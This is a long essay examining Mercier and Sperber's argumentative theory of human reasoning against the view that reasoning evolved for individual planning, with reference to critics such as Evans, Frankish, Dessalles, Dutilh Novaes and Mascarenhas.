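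1. People should be good at producing and evaluating arguments, and they should reason best when they argue, especially in group discussions.
2. When they produce arguments, they should show a strong confirmation bias.
3. When they think alone about one of their opinions, they should mostly look for arguments that support it, as if preparing for a discussion.
4. When they reason about a decision, they should move towards an option that they can easily justify, even if another would be better.

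They make the second prediction more specific. The bias should appear only in argumentative situations and only when people produce arguments, and it should favour their own claims.

These predictions address a common complaint about evolutionary psychology, that nobody could prove its explanations wrong. Mercier compares reasoning to a hammer, since someone who thinks a hammer is for driving screws can try it and find out that he is wrong. Mercier and Sperber say that we should consider their theory falsified if reasoning lacks the strengths and weaknesses that suit argument, and even more so if its main features suit some other function. They would also see evidence against the theory if people could easily set the bias aside, or if they showed it only in argumentative settings.

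That last condition is hard to square with their prediction that the bias should occur *only* in argumentative situations. The third prediction suggests they mean that people who think alone may be anticipating an argument, and so can show the bias even though nobody is arguing with them. But if private thought counts as an argumentative situation whenever someone might later have to defend her view, restricting the bias to argumentative situations rules out very little.

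Sperber and colleagues suggest a way to test this idea. They speculate that a person reasoning alone typically imagines some kind of communication, such as a claim someone might put to her or a dialogue in which she takes both sides. If so, encouraging her to imagine it should help her reason, and preventing it should make reasoning harder. If neither had an effect, there would be less reason to treat solitary thought as a rehearsal for argument.

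It also matters when the evidence was gathered. Mercier says that as of 2011 he and Sperber had mostly reviewed existing research, and that Sperber came up with the theory after considering how badly people seemed to reason. Psychologists already knew about confirmation bias. Explaining it supports the theory, but less than correctly predicting a new result would.

Mercier and Sperber concede that most of their predictions can also be derived from other theories. They still prefer theirs because it explains *why* people have these biases and brings together findings that psychologists had explained separately. These are real advantages, but they don't show that the explanation is true. The most useful evidence will come from cases where the theories make different predictions, such as a choice in which the best option is not the easiest to justify. The argumentative theory predicts that reasoning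 will lead people to the option that is easier to justify, while the classical view predicts that it will lead them to the better one.

### What *The Enigma of Reason* added

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber added a second function to their theory, arguing that people use reasons to justify their own beliefs and actions as well as to persuade. Because the theory now covered more than argument, they renamed it *interactionist*.

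Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, explain the new function through cooperation. Humans cooperate with people outside their families more than any other primate does, so they need to know who is competent and fair. They see only some of what others do, and what they see is often ambiguous, so they rely heavily on what people say about one another. A person with a bad reputation may struggle to find partners, which gives her a strong incentive to explain herself. Her listeners have an incentive to check her explanation, since a false one could lead them to trust the wrong person.

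Suppose the woman accepts the job in another city. Her employer may think her disloyal for leaving so soon, so she explains that she wants to live nearer her parents. She gives this reason to keep his good opinion, not to persuade him to move too, and it may work even if it played no part in her choice. The reason also commits her to some extent. If she soon took a better-paid job much farther from her parents, he would have grounds to doubt what she had told him.

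This second function, justifying oneself, lets the theory explain some reasoning that persuasion doesn't explain well, such as looking for reasons after making a decision. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any search for supporting reasons could count as preparing to persuade somebody or to justify oneself.

In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber agree that people sometimes give reasons to show which side they are on, but deny that reasoning evolved for this. People can show their allegiance just as well by stating an opinion or wearing a badge, so showing allegiance does not explain why they would need an ability to produce and evaluate reasons.

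The book also describes the production of reasons as both biased and lazy, in that people put little effort into their reasons. The laziness follows from the way conversations work. In Mercier's example, Martin says that his commute would be shorter from Brooklyn, and Sarah replies that hers would be longer. He points out that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have anticipated her objection, but she might have raised many others, such as that the journey would be at rush hour or would take her through unpleasant parts of the city. It is easier for him to offer a simple reason first and improve it if she objects. Children also learn from such objections. A child who says she grabbed her brother's toy "because I want it" soon learns that this persuades nobody.

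A person thinking alone has nobody to object, so she may accept weak reasons for what she already believes. This laziness is harder to explain on the planner view, since someone who moves house for a weak reason may discover the problem only after the move. But people save effort in all sorts of tasks, so laziness alone would be poor evidence that reasoning evolved for argument. The argumentative theory also predicts that the same people will be demanding when they hear somebody else's reasons, which is a more telling test.

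Mercier and Sperber also describe reason as a *module*, a specialised mechanism with its own function. This develops their 2011 idea that intuitions about reasons come from one mechanism among many. Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agrees that reasoning is a type of intuition but asks in what sense, if any, it is a module. The term is difficult partly because the philosopher Jerry Fodor used it for mechanisms that have little access to the rest of what a person knows, whereas people draw on all kinds of knowledge to judge an argument. Mercier and Sperber use the word more loosely.

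They also became less willing to accept that reasoning has a function in private thought. In a 2011 reply to commentators, they conceded that helping people think alone might be one function of reasoning, though not the main one. In the *Précis*, they call solitary reasoning a "derivative usage" and a "mere byproduct" of an ability that evolved for exchanging reasons with others.

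## Positions between the two

Several researchers accept part of each view. Some think reasoning began as argument but now helps people think for themselves. Others agree that reasoning is social but doubt that it evolved mainly to persuade and inform. Many of their proposals come from commentaries published with Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article, along with a reply.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Why reason?*, a 2018 review of *The Enigma of Reason*, treats the dispute as one about whether private or shared reasoning came first. In the standard story, people first reasoned privately to make better judgements and choices, and began to reason together once they could communicate. Mercier and Sperber reverse the order. In the summary *Why reason?* gives of their position, reasoning first served speakers and listeners and "perhaps" acquired a private function later. This summary allows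 more room for a private function than their own *Précis* does.

### From arguing to thinking alone

Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument. If it did, he says, humans later co-opted it for reflective thinking and for choosing between actions by their consequences. He thinks this private use became much more than a by-product.

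Mercier and Sperber had said that learning in general deals with novelty and anticipates the future. Evans answers that the learning humans share with other animals only lets them repeat what has worked before. People can't learn to avoid a nuclear war by trial and error. Politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they foresaw the consequences, and Evans doubts that any other animal could do anything similar. But politicians discuss such decisions with advisers and defend them in public, so the example doesn't isolate what reasoning does for someone thinking alone.

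In the 1970s, Evans and Wason proposed that something unconscious draws participants in Wason's selection task to certain cards, and that they then use explicit reasoning to make up justifications. Mercier and Sperber hold a similar view. Evans adds that, according to later work, participants who cannot find a justification may hold back from choosing a card that attracts them. Looking for a justification can therefore stop someone from making a choice, even if she began by wanting to defend it.

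Evans also suggests that the distinctively human "new mind" was an evolutionary accident. It required language, a large forebrain and the ability to think about thoughts, and he doubts that any of these evolved because humans needed a new mind. If such a need could drive evolution, he says, other animals would surely have developed human-like intelligence. This last argument is weak because species differ in the abilities they start with and in the drawbacks a larger brain would have for them, so selection could favour an ability in one species and not in others.

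Mercier and Sperber allow that helping people think on their own may have become one function of reasoning, but only if it contributed enough to survival and reproduction. Evans's examples of nuclear weapons and climate models don't show this, because both are far too recent to have shaped the human mind.

They also ask what reasoning adds to imagination and simulation in anticipating the future. The woman with the job offer can picture herself in the new city without considering any reasons. Mercier and Sperber suggest that System 2 may be a collection of mechanisms, including reasoning, planning, imagination and strategic thinking. These might all draw on working memory, which could explain why people who do well on one test of thinking tend to do well on others. If they are right, people might have evolved to plan without reasoning having been exapted for it, which matters for whether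 exaptation can rescue the planner view.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran propose another way reasoning could be both social and private. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they suggest that reasoning is an internal version of conversation whose main function is to help a person reach new conclusions. The woman might ask herself what she would do if her partner couldn't find work, much as a friend might ask her. Her thinking would be structured like a dialogue, but she would not be trying to persuade anyone.

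Mercier and Sperber treat this two-sided structure as evidence for their theory. They say a computer scientist writing a program to reason for itself would not need two sides, and most such programs produce arguments without any back-and-forth. They conclude that people reason in dialogue because reasoning evolved for argument.

John Fox, who designs decision tools for medicine, reports experience that weakens this reply. His group's early programs used logic and probability, and they were hard to extend, partly because they kept no record of the reasons for a conclusion and so could not re-examine it. The group therefore developed a system that stores arguments for and against each diagnosis or treatment, together with how much confidence each argument warrants. This shows that a designer may want opposing arguments even in a program that is not conversing with another agent and has nobody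 to persuade.

### Arguing with oneself

Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran admit that myside bias fits Mercier and Sperber's theory better than their own, because someone deliberating for herself has no good reason to look mainly for support for her own view. The philosopher Keith Frankish tries to provide a reason. He agrees with Mercier and Sperber that reasoning evolved for public argument, but thinks people have since put it to private use, partly to defend their decisions against their own later doubts. If the woman accepts the job but reopens the question every week, she may never settle in the new city, even if moving was a reasonable choice. A stock of reasons for moving would help her keep to her plan.

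Mercier and Sperber reply that if weak resolve had been a serious problem, selection would presumably have strengthened resolve directly. They also expect the habit of bolstering decisions to do more harm than good. But resolve that depends on reasons has an advantage over plain stubbornness, because a person who can no longer find a reason for her plan may drop it. Frankish's proposal is plausible, but he offers no evidence that people who bolster their decisions do better than people who don't.

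The decision researchers Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb think that emotion can turn an arguer into a good decision maker. People regret deciding badly as well as bad outcomes, and to avoid regretting the decision itself they must justify it to themselves. Connolly and Reb tested the idea with the *attraction effect*, in which an irrelevant extra option makes another option look better. For example, someone torn between a small, cheap flat and a large, expensive one may lean towards the large one after seeing a third flat that costs as much as the large one but is slightly smaller.

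The attraction effect grew when participants had to justify their choice to others, but disappeared when the researchers prompted them to think about regret. This suggests that people can demand better justifications from themselves than they expect others to demand, which one would not predict if private reasoning were just preparation for public argument. Mercier and Sperber reply that mechanisms for avoiding regret need not involve arguments and so fall outside their definition of reasoning. That reply fits this case poorly, because Connolly and Reb describe participants as justifying their decisions.

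### What the arguer gains

Jean-Louis Dessalles accepts that solitary reasoning is a by-product of arguing, but asks why anyone argues. He takes Mercier and Sperber to say that argument evolved to improve the knowledge people share. He objects that a speaker doesn't need to correct her own beliefs in public, and that it is unclear what she gains by correcting other people's. Natural selection acts on the traits of organisms, and he writes that shared knowledge "belongs to the phenotype of no one".

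In Dessalles's alternative, people first checked what others said for contradictions to detect lies. Speakers therefore risked seeming to contradict themselves, so they evolved the ability to show that their claims were consistent after all. People then began to display both skills. Suppose Lucy says that Gil is 22 and a doctor. A listener who points out that doctors train for longer than that gains standing with the others. If Lucy answers that Gil is still a student and she was speaking loosely, she regains hers. For Dessalles, reasoning serves whoever is showing off, and any improvement in what people know is a side effect.

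He thinks this explains why people argue so much about trivial things, and why they are better at finding faults in other people's reasoning than in their own. He also teases his fellow commentators, suggesting that they might have been less keen to point out errors in the article if the journal had left out their names.

Mercier and Sperber answer that they always meant that speakers argue for what it benefits them to have others believe, not for the good of shared knowledge. Martin, for example, argues for Brooklyn because he wants to live there. The benefits go to individuals, so Dessalles's puzzle does not arise.

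Mercier and Sperber add that people show off with almost everything they can do, and that running impresses others partly because it is useful. If reasoning had evolved for display, people should craft impressive arguments, but they usually settle for the first one that will do. Mercier and Sperber conclude that reasoning is "more like a crow's than a peacock's tail", meaning that it is built more for use than for display.

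This is a good reply if elaborate arguments impress people most. But Dessalles stresses being first to notice something, and a quick, simple objection might impress an audience more than a careful one. A better test would vary the audience and the stakes separately. If people argue to display their skill, they should try harder when others are watching, even if nothing depends on whether the listener agrees, whereas people who argue to persuade should try harder when agreement matters, even without an audience.

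The psychologist David Pietraszewski suggests that people also argue to show whose side they are on. Contrary to the argumentative theory, he therefore expects them to care as much about who is arguing as about what that person says. Mercier and Sperber attribute such uses of argument to a wider set of social abilities.

### Benefits to the group

Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Nathan DeWall extend the social view from reasoning to conscious thought in general. They argue that thoughts could guide behaviour just as well if they were unconscious, but that people can tell others only what they are conscious of. They conclude that much of human thinking is for talking, and that people take part in a culture through talk and argument. Over generations, a culture builds up knowledge of farming or mathematics that nobody could work out alone.

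In experiments by DeWall and colleagues, participants reasoned better when the task engaged their conscious processing and much worse when something else occupied their conscious attention. Engaging or occupying unconscious processing made no difference. These results link logical reasoning to consciousness, but they don't show what consciousness is for. Rolls also holds that people are conscious of the thoughts they use to correct their plans, and he would expect much the same results.

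Mercier and Sperber welcome the proposal but doubt that contributing to culture is a function of reasoning. Most arguments are about things like who forgot to close the door or whether to take the bus, and their conclusions never spread through a culture. People rarely reason to improve laws or discover new techniques.

The philosopher Andy Norman puts more weight on cooperation. *Picking Sides* (Stimmel, 2016), an article from Carnegie Mellon University, describes his theory that reasoning evolved to align people's mental states with the world and with one another. For instance, hunters who disagree about where the herd has gone need to find out where it is and set off in the same direction. If each follows his own opinion, the one who is right may have too little help to catch anything. Norman thinks reasoning let human ancestors build the shared outlook that such work requires.

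So reasoning serves everyone taking part if they want the same thing. When they don't, a speaker who persuades others to adopt her plan may be the only one to benefit. Norman allows for this when he says that people mostly reason "to get others to think like us". His theory also has to explain why people need reasons at all, since hunters could agree by following a leader. His best answer is that reasoning aims at being right as well as at agreement. Hunters who follow a leader will agree even if he is wrong, but exchanging reasons gives them a chance to notice his mistake.

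Frankish raises the possibility that reasoning might have evolved because it benefits groups, since groups that reason together often find the right answer and early humans depended heavily on solving problems together. This would be *group selection*, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it. But members of a group also compete with one another, and someone who lets the others argue and then adopts the winning plan gets the benefit without the effort. Group selection can favour arguing only if the differences between groups outweigh this advantage within them.

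Mercier and Sperber do not need to solve that problem, because in their theory arguing benefits individuals. They say that a benefit to the group is not enough to show that reasoning evolved to provide it. Baumeister and colleagues can accept this, because they suggest that individuals who argued poorly would have participated less in their culture, which may have reduced their chances of surviving and reproducing.

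In *The enduring enigma of reason*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes objects to ruling out the possibility that reasoning is a group adaptation. The fact that groups reason well cannot settle the matter, because an ability that benefits each member may also help the group. Cases where the interests of a member and the group conflict would be more useful evidence, such as when a member might be able to talk the group into a plan that helps her and harms everyone else. If people readily argue for such plans, that would support Mercier and Sperber's view, though group selection could still have shaped reasoning without removing all self-interest.

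### How culture shapes argument

Dutilh Novaes also questions whether myside bias is an adaptation, and she explores how social and cultural surroundings might shape the way people produce and judge arguments. A child whose family expects evidence might learn to argue differently from one whose family expects deference. This approach leaves open whether reasoning first served individuals or groups.

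The psychologist Deanna Kuhn has found that practice makes a lasting difference. Her group had middle-school students argue with one another electronically about serious issues for several months and gave them transcripts to study afterwards. At first, the students mostly stated their own views and paid little attention to their opponents. Later, they answered each other's points in long exchanges. They also wrote better essays on a new topic than a matched comparison group at the same school, and more often discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. Practising argument together therefore helped them when they worked alone, as Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran's view would suggest.

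Mercier and Sperber compare such training to lessons in grammar and composition. Just as people can speak fluently without being able to say what a verb is, they can argue without being able to write a balanced essay. Mercier and Sperber also know of no culture whose members cannot reason or argue, although styles of argument differ. In *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*, Sperber compares reason with sex. People learn some of their sexual skills from others, but nobody would infer from this that sex evolved equally for solitary use. He is right that people can learn through interaction to use an ability that evolved for interaction, but they could equally learn that way to use one that evolved for planning. Evidence of tuning therefore doesn't favour either view.

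Dutilh Novaes, Sterelny, and Chater and Oaksford criticised the claim that reason is a module. Mercier and Sperber replied that psychologists and biologists have made good use of looser definitions of a module than Fodor's. Settling this dispute would not by itself show whom reasoning serves.

### The thinker as her own audience

Chater and Oaksford also ask how being rational as an individual relates to being rational in an exchange with others. They suggest that logic, probability theory and game theory could help answer this question. Oaksford's 2011 commentary, which draws on his work with Ulrike Hahn, shows how probability might help. Hahn and Oaksford describe argument as an attempt to persuade "yourself or others", so the speaker and the listener can be the same person.

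Imagine a sanctuary with 1,000 birds, in the proportions that Oaksford uses:

| | White | Not white | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swans | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Other birds | 50 | 850 | 900 |

Someone argues that a bird she saw was white because it was a swan. Her opponent replies that it was not a swan and so was not white. In strict logic, the reply is a fallacy, since other birds can be white. But an argument can be good without being conclusive, and Hahn and Oaksford measure how good it is in two ways. Its *strength* is the probability of the conclusion if the premises are true. Its *force* is how much the argument changes the conclusion's probability.

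If the bird was a swan, the chance that it was white is 50 in 100, or 50 per cent. If it was some other bird, the chance is 50 in 900, or about 6 per cent. The first argument therefore has a lot of force, because being a swan makes a bird nine times as likely to be white. The opponent's argument has less force, because other birds are only about twice as likely as swans not to be white. But its conclusion is much more probable, at 850 in 900, or about 94 per cent, so each side can claim to have the better argument.

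A listener can use this calculation to judge what somebody tells her, and a person thinking alone can use it to judge her own evidence. The ability to evaluate arguments well might thus have evolved for either purpose. Mercier and Sperber welcome the account but note that it describes how people should change their beliefs, not why they evolved the ability to do so.

In *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, Mascarenhas (2019) doubts that the two sides are studying the same thing. He credits Mercier and Sperber with isolating one part of reasoning and explaining how it differs from the rest. But he argues that the traditional approach is still a valid way to study another ability also called "reasoning", and that Mercier and Sperber's approach is no better a foundation for studying it.

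| Account | Whom reasoning serves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Planner view | The thinker | She works out plans for her long-term interests. |
| Argumentative theory | Speaker and listener | The speaker persuades, and the listener avoids being misled. |
| Evans | Speaker and listener first, then also the thinker | People exapted argument for reflection and choice. |
| Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran | The thinker | She deliberates by means of an internal conversation. |
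| Frankish | Speaker, listener and perhaps the group first, then also the thinker | She defends her decisions against her later doubts. |
| Connolly and Reb | Mainly the speaker, but the thinker when she fears regret | She has to justify her choice to herself. |
| Dessalles | Whoever is showing off | Exposing or explaining away a contradiction earns standing. |
| Baumeister and colleagues | The group and its members | People share thoughts and take part in a culture. |
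| Norman | People working together | They reach a shared and accurate outlook. |
| Dutilh Novaes | Individuals or groups (left open) | Cultural surroundings tune how people argue. |
| Chater and Oaksford | Speaker and listener, who may be one person | Arguments change how strongly someone believes a claim. |

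## Whether the two views conflict

Most of these compromises let people think for themselves with an ability that evolved for argument. That would not help a planner much if the ability worked badly whenever she used it alone. A critic of the planner view could argue as follows:

1. The main evolved function of explicit reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments.
2. A mechanism keeps its design features when people put it to other uses.
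3. When someone deliberates alone, those features pull her towards conclusions that are easy to justify to others, even when another conclusion would serve her better.
4. So explicit reasoning is not a reliable planner for the individual.

Mercier and Sperber defend the claim about evolution and the claim about justifiable conclusions, though they don't set out the argument in this form. They mostly reason in the opposite direction, treating the tendency towards justifiable conclusions as evidence that reasoning evolved for argument. A critic therefore can't use the evolutionary claim to prove that the tendency exists. Only experiments on people's choices can show that. If the experiments are good, their results count against the planner whatever reasoning evolved for, and the evolutionary claim only explains those results.

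The conclusion is also stronger than anything Mercier and Sperber say. They think that reasoning probably leads to good decisions in most cases, because better decisions tend to be easier to justify. Keith Frankish makes the same point in his commentary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone faces 100 choices and that the best option is also the easiest to defend in 90 of them. If she always picks the most defensible option, she will choose well 90 times. That is a great improvement if her intuitions alone would have got 70 right, but she would do better to trust them if they would have got 95. So judging whether reasoning is reliable requires knowing what the person would otherwise have relied on.

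### Two meanings of "reasoning"

The two sides mean different things by "reasoning". Mercier and Sperber count producing a plan from preferences and beliefs as inference, which need not be conscious. Some commentators objected that reasoning includes working out what to do. Mercier and Sperber replied that intuition guides the vast majority of people's actions, and that their theory doesn't cover those intuitive actions. Reasoning as they define it supplies a justification for a course of action "without directly triggering it".

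Rolls uses "reasoning" to mean working out the plan itself, one "if … then" step after another. A person can do this consciously and in words while thinking only about the events she expects. When the woman with the job offer works out what would happen if she moved, she is predicting events. She starts to reason in Mercier and Sperber's sense when she asks whether her partner's experience is a good reason to expect him to find work.

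If "explicit reasoning" in the conclusion covers everything Rolls calls reasoning, the critic has changed the term's meaning partway through the argument. If the term keeps its narrower meaning, the conclusion is only that weighing reasons is an unreliable way to plan, so someone might still plan well by picturing what each choice would lead to.

Mascarenhas relies on a similar distinction when he defends the traditional approach against *The Enigma of Reason*. He calls inferences about the world *first-order*, and points out that animals make them too, such as when they work out what to eat or when to flee. *Higher-order* inferences are about other inferences and the reasons for them. He thinks that Mercier and Sperber explain higher-order inferences very well, but that many of the theories they criticise were about first-order ones.

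One of Mascarenhas's examples is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Mascarenhas observes that "ten cents" comes to mind before any thought about why it might be right, so an explanation of that first answer needn't mention arguing. Mercier and Sperber's theory becomes relevant when somebody tells the participant that she is wrong and she starts to defend or check her answer.

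Mascarenhas says the same about the puzzle of Linda, the supposed feminist bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people replace a hard question about probability with an easier one about how typical Linda seems. People could do this without considering any reasons, so a theory of why they exchange reasons doesn't count against the proposal. He concludes that higher-order inferences most plausibly exist for social interaction and first-order inferences for making decisions.

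Rolls's planner doesn't fit neatly into either category, so this distinction doesn't easily reconcile the two views. The planner's predictions are first-order because they are about the world, but her planning is slow and deliberate, unlike the quick, intuitive first-order inferences that Mascarenhas describes. Mercier and Sperber leave room for such thinking by suggesting that planning and imagination may be mechanisms separate from reasoning, but they offer this as a direction for research, not a worked-out theory.

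It can also be hard to tell which kind of inference someone is making. Mascarenhas says that when he tries Wason's selection task, no card attracts him at first. He is puzzled, deliberates, and reaches the wrong answer together with his reasons for it. Wason and Evans had thought that certain cards attract people first and that the reasons come afterwards. One person's introspection can't settle this, and Mascarenhas suspects that both kinds of process may contribute to the error. He asks researchers to find ways of telling them apart. Without them, either side could credit every success to its own kind of thinking and blame the other kind for the failures.

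It is fair for Mercier and Sperber to reply to critics of their definition that offering another one isn't enough. A critic would have to show that their definition fails to pick out something distinct enough to study, and Mascarenhas agrees that it picks out something distinct. The important question for the planner view is therefore how much of planning consists of reasoning in Mercier and Sperber's sense.

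### Where plans depend on reasons

Planners need reasons when they compare plans. Suppose the woman could move now, or stay for a year and then apply elsewhere. Even if she correctly predicts the outcome of each plan, she still has to choose. She might simply like one future better. But if she asks whether living near her parents is a better reason than keeping her friends, she is reasoning in both senses of the word.

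Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson, commenting on the 2011 article, argued that some kind of deliberate reasoning must have evolved to settle conflicts between the mind's intuitive conclusions. Mercier and Sperber replied that every complex animal faces such conflicts, such as when what it sees contradicts what it remembers, and that intuitive mechanisms routinely resolve them. Their reply is surely right about a bird that returns to a tree and finds the fruit gone, but it is less convincing about a woman who must weigh her parents' needs in old age against her own career, because neither consideration shows that the other is mistaken.

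The two sides also make different predictions about hard choices. Rolls says that the reasoning system sometimes can't get the evidence needed for a clear decision, and that emotions may then determine the choice. Mercier and Sperber say that when people have only weak intuitions, reasoning can lead them to choose the option they can most easily find reasons for. Both accounts could be true of different choices, but they conflict when someone has weak feelings and poor evidence. Rolls's account suggests that even a slight feeling will determine the choice, while Mercier and Sperber's suggests that the reason that comes most easily to mind will.

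Planners also need reasons to find the faulty step in a failed plan. The woman who is unhappy a year after moving must recall what she expected and why. She may have expected her partner to find work because he had found it quickly before. Thinking about a premise and the conclusion it was meant to support is explicit reasoning by Mercier and Sperber's definition. It is also the higher-order thought that Rolls connects with consciousness, so in this case the two theories are about the same activity.

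The two views make different predictions about how someone whose plan has failed will look for the cause. Her search should tend to end at the step that failed if reasoning evolved for repairing plans, but at a fault she can comfortably admit if reasoning evolved for persuading others and justifying oneself. In the second case, she might blame the rents, which nobody could have foreseen, and pass over her misjudgement of the job, which her friends had warned her about.

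Myside bias would not always lead her to protect the plan. Mercier and Sperber say people readily find flaws in claims they disagree with, so if she now wants to go home, she may find fault even with steps that worked. An experimenter could test this with a plan that contains one known mistake. Some participants would adopt the plan as their own, and others would receive it as a stranger's. After the plan failed, the experimenter would compare how often each group found the mistake. If participants who had adopted the plan blamed the wrong step more often than the others did, that would support the argumentative theory.

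### Three ways to serve the individual

The critic's argument also depends on what it means for a conclusion to "serve" someone. Reasoning might raise her *fitness*, meaning her success in passing on her genes. It might help her pursue her own goals, even when those goals conflict with spreading her genes. Or it might give her true beliefs and good decisions when she thinks alone.

In an experiment that Mercier and Sperber discuss, most participants chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although more than half expected to enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber call the cockroach "certainly the wrong one" to choose. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran reply that if human ancestors had faced a similar choice, the person who reasoned and took the larger piece would have done better. Both claims could be right, because food that raises a person's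 fitness may still give her less of what she wants.

| How reasoning might serve the individual | Argumentative theory | Planner view |
|---|---|---|
| It raises her fitness. | Yes. She persuades others and avoids being misled. | Yes. Long-term plans are often good for her genes too. |
| It helps her pursue her own goals against the spread of her genes. | The theory leaves this open. | Yes. |
| It gives her true beliefs and good decisions when she thinks alone. | Sometimes, but this is not its main function. | Yes. |

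The argumentative theory is compatible with the view that reasoning raises fitness, since Mercier and Sperber think reasoning serves "the social interests of individuals". They reject the idea that reasoning is mainly for solitary thinkers. Philosophy Now's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber* quotes them describing it as the view that the function of reason is "to help individuals achieve greater knowledge and make better decisions on their own".

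A listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones gains true beliefs, and Mercier and Sperber consider this the main thing that reasoning does for individual thought. Mascarenhas sees an unresolved tension here, because he finds it unclear how listeners' strong interest in not being misled follows from the general view that reasoning is for social interaction. Mercier and Sperber can answer that speakers would not benefit from arguing without competent listeners. But this means that even on the argumentative theory, half of what reasoning evolved to do is to help a person get things right by evaluating arguments.

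The theory has little direct bearing on whether people pursue their own goals at their genes' expense. Arguing can help them do so. For example, a musician whose parents keep asking for grandchildren may persuade them to stop. She would be using reasoning as Mercier and Sperber think it evolved to be used, and the result would suit her without spreading her genes. So people can act as what Rolls calls selfish phenotypes without planning alone. The theory could undermine his claim only where people have to work out alone what to do, and only if they still reason like arguers and this does harm.

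### Whether reputation counts

A clear advantage of choosing an option that is easy to justify is that other people will accept it. Mercier and Sperber think people protect their good reputation by justifying themselves. *Three Questions About the Social Function of Reason* (Prochownik, 2019) also discusses this. A good reputation benefits the individual, and the benefit may be large.

A manager might buy from a well-known supplier even though an unknown one looks slightly better. If the goods arrive late, her colleagues will forgive her more easily than if she had taken a chance on the unknown one. Mercier and Sperber say that someone who chose for good reasons can at least defend her decision if it turns out badly. The well-known supplier may therefore have been a good choice for her even if it was a poor one for the company.

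The critic's claim must therefore be that people choose justifiable options even when another would be better, counting the effect on their reputation. This is plausible when nobody is watching, since someone who eats a chocolate alone gains no standing by having picked the larger one. It is harder to show for jobs and houses, because family and friends will ask for an explanation and may remember it for years. But a defender of reasoning can't assume that every seemingly bad choice brought a hidden gain in reputation, because then no experiment could reveal a bad choice. The gain has to be measurable separately from the choice, such as by asking observers whom they would trust.

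The desire for a good reputation further complicates the planner view. Rolls lists acceptance by a group among the rewards that genes specify, so a person who gives up music to please her neighbours may be following a goal that her genes set. She may equally have decided, after thinking about it, that their respect matters more to her than music. Stanovich would have her ask whether she wants to desire their respect. If she does, a good reputation is one of her own goals, however she came by it.

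### Function and use

A defender of the planner view can reply that people can use an ability for purposes other than the one it evolved for. Mercier and Sperber agree, and Rolls relies on the same point when he calls choices that help no gene an "unforeseen consequence" of reasoning. If reasoning evolved mainly for argument, Rolls would have to give up or qualify his suggestion that it evolved because long-term planning helped the genes, but he could still claim that people now use it to plan for themselves.

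Putting a feature to a new use doesn't by itself change its design, but the old design does harm only if it matters for the new use. For example, feet that suit walking better than running slow a runner but don't hinder a driver. Natural selection can also modify a feature once the new use becomes important enough.

Practice can also change how people use an ability. Mercier and Sperber allow that people can learn to stand back from their own opinions and consider alternatives, and they presume that the roughly 10 per cent who solve the selection task alone do this. They describe it as a limited skill that goes against a natural disposition. They say that Sherlock Holmes can think up several explanations and test them one by one, but that he lives in a world Conan Doyle rigged for him. Real people who think alone have to be both "judge and advocate" of their own ideas.

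If design features persist, though, the useful ones should persist along with the harmful ones. A person who can judge other people's arguments can apply some of that ability to her own. Mercier and Sperber say that by anticipating objections she may notice flaws in her own hypotheses and revise them, and that if she looks for arguments for her opinion and finds none, she may come to like it less. They call this an "indirect individual effect" of an effort aimed at other people, but it could still save her from a bad plan.

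The harm done by the pull towards justifiable conclusions also depends on the standards of those a person expects to convince. People often make the mistake of continuing with a failing project because of the money already spent on it. Mercier and Sperber mention people who avoid this mistake and justify their choice with a rule they learned in class. Someone whose colleagues know the rule can easily defend abandoning the project, while someone whose colleagues admire persistence will find it easier to defend carrying on. The same preference for what is easy to justify would lead the first person to a better choice and the second to a worse one.

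### The musician without children

Rolls mentions, in one sentence, that a person might forgo children to devote herself to music. How she made that choice matters a great deal in judging whether her reasoning served her against her genes, as it seems to have done. She could have made it in at least three ways.

Suppose she had always expected to have children. Then she works out that if she has a child soon, she will have to turn down tours, which will lose her her place in the ensemble, and that she will probably never get it back. She cares more about music, so she decides against children. Reasoning in Rolls's sense changes what she does, and reasoning in Mercier and Sperber's sense also plays a part when she judges that losing her place is a good enough reason.

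Alternatively, she may never have wanted children, and the tours may have occurred to her only when her mother asked for an explanation. Benjamin Franklin's remark about finding a reason for whatever one has a mind to do came from a similar episode, which Weber and Johnson recount in their commentary on Mercier and Sperber. Franklin believed in vegetarianism, but on a sea voyage the smell of freshly caught fish tempted him. He recalled that the fish had eaten smaller fish, and he ate it. If the musician chose as Franklin did, her reasoning justified a choice she had already made. Rolls could accept this, since he thinks people often confabulate reasons for what emotion has led them to do.

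Alternatively, she may have leaned towards a life without children and begun looking for reasons to give her family. If she had found only weak ones, she might have changed her mind. Her reasoning would then have begun as preparation for an argument and still affected her choice.

She could give the same explanation in all three cases, so it would be more informative to know what she would have done if the ensemble had stopped touring. If the tours were her reason for choosing, she should at least reconsider, but if they were an excuse, she will probably find another. Even this test could mislead, because someone with several good reasons can lose one without needing to change her mind.

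Whether reasoning produced her choice and whether the choice served her are separate questions. A woman who never wanted children may be very happy without them, even if her reasoning did little more than satisfy her mother. A woman who reasoned her way to the same life may regret it because she was wrong about the tours. Having no children is unlikely to raise her fitness in either case, so we can't infer directly from her choice why reasoning evolved.

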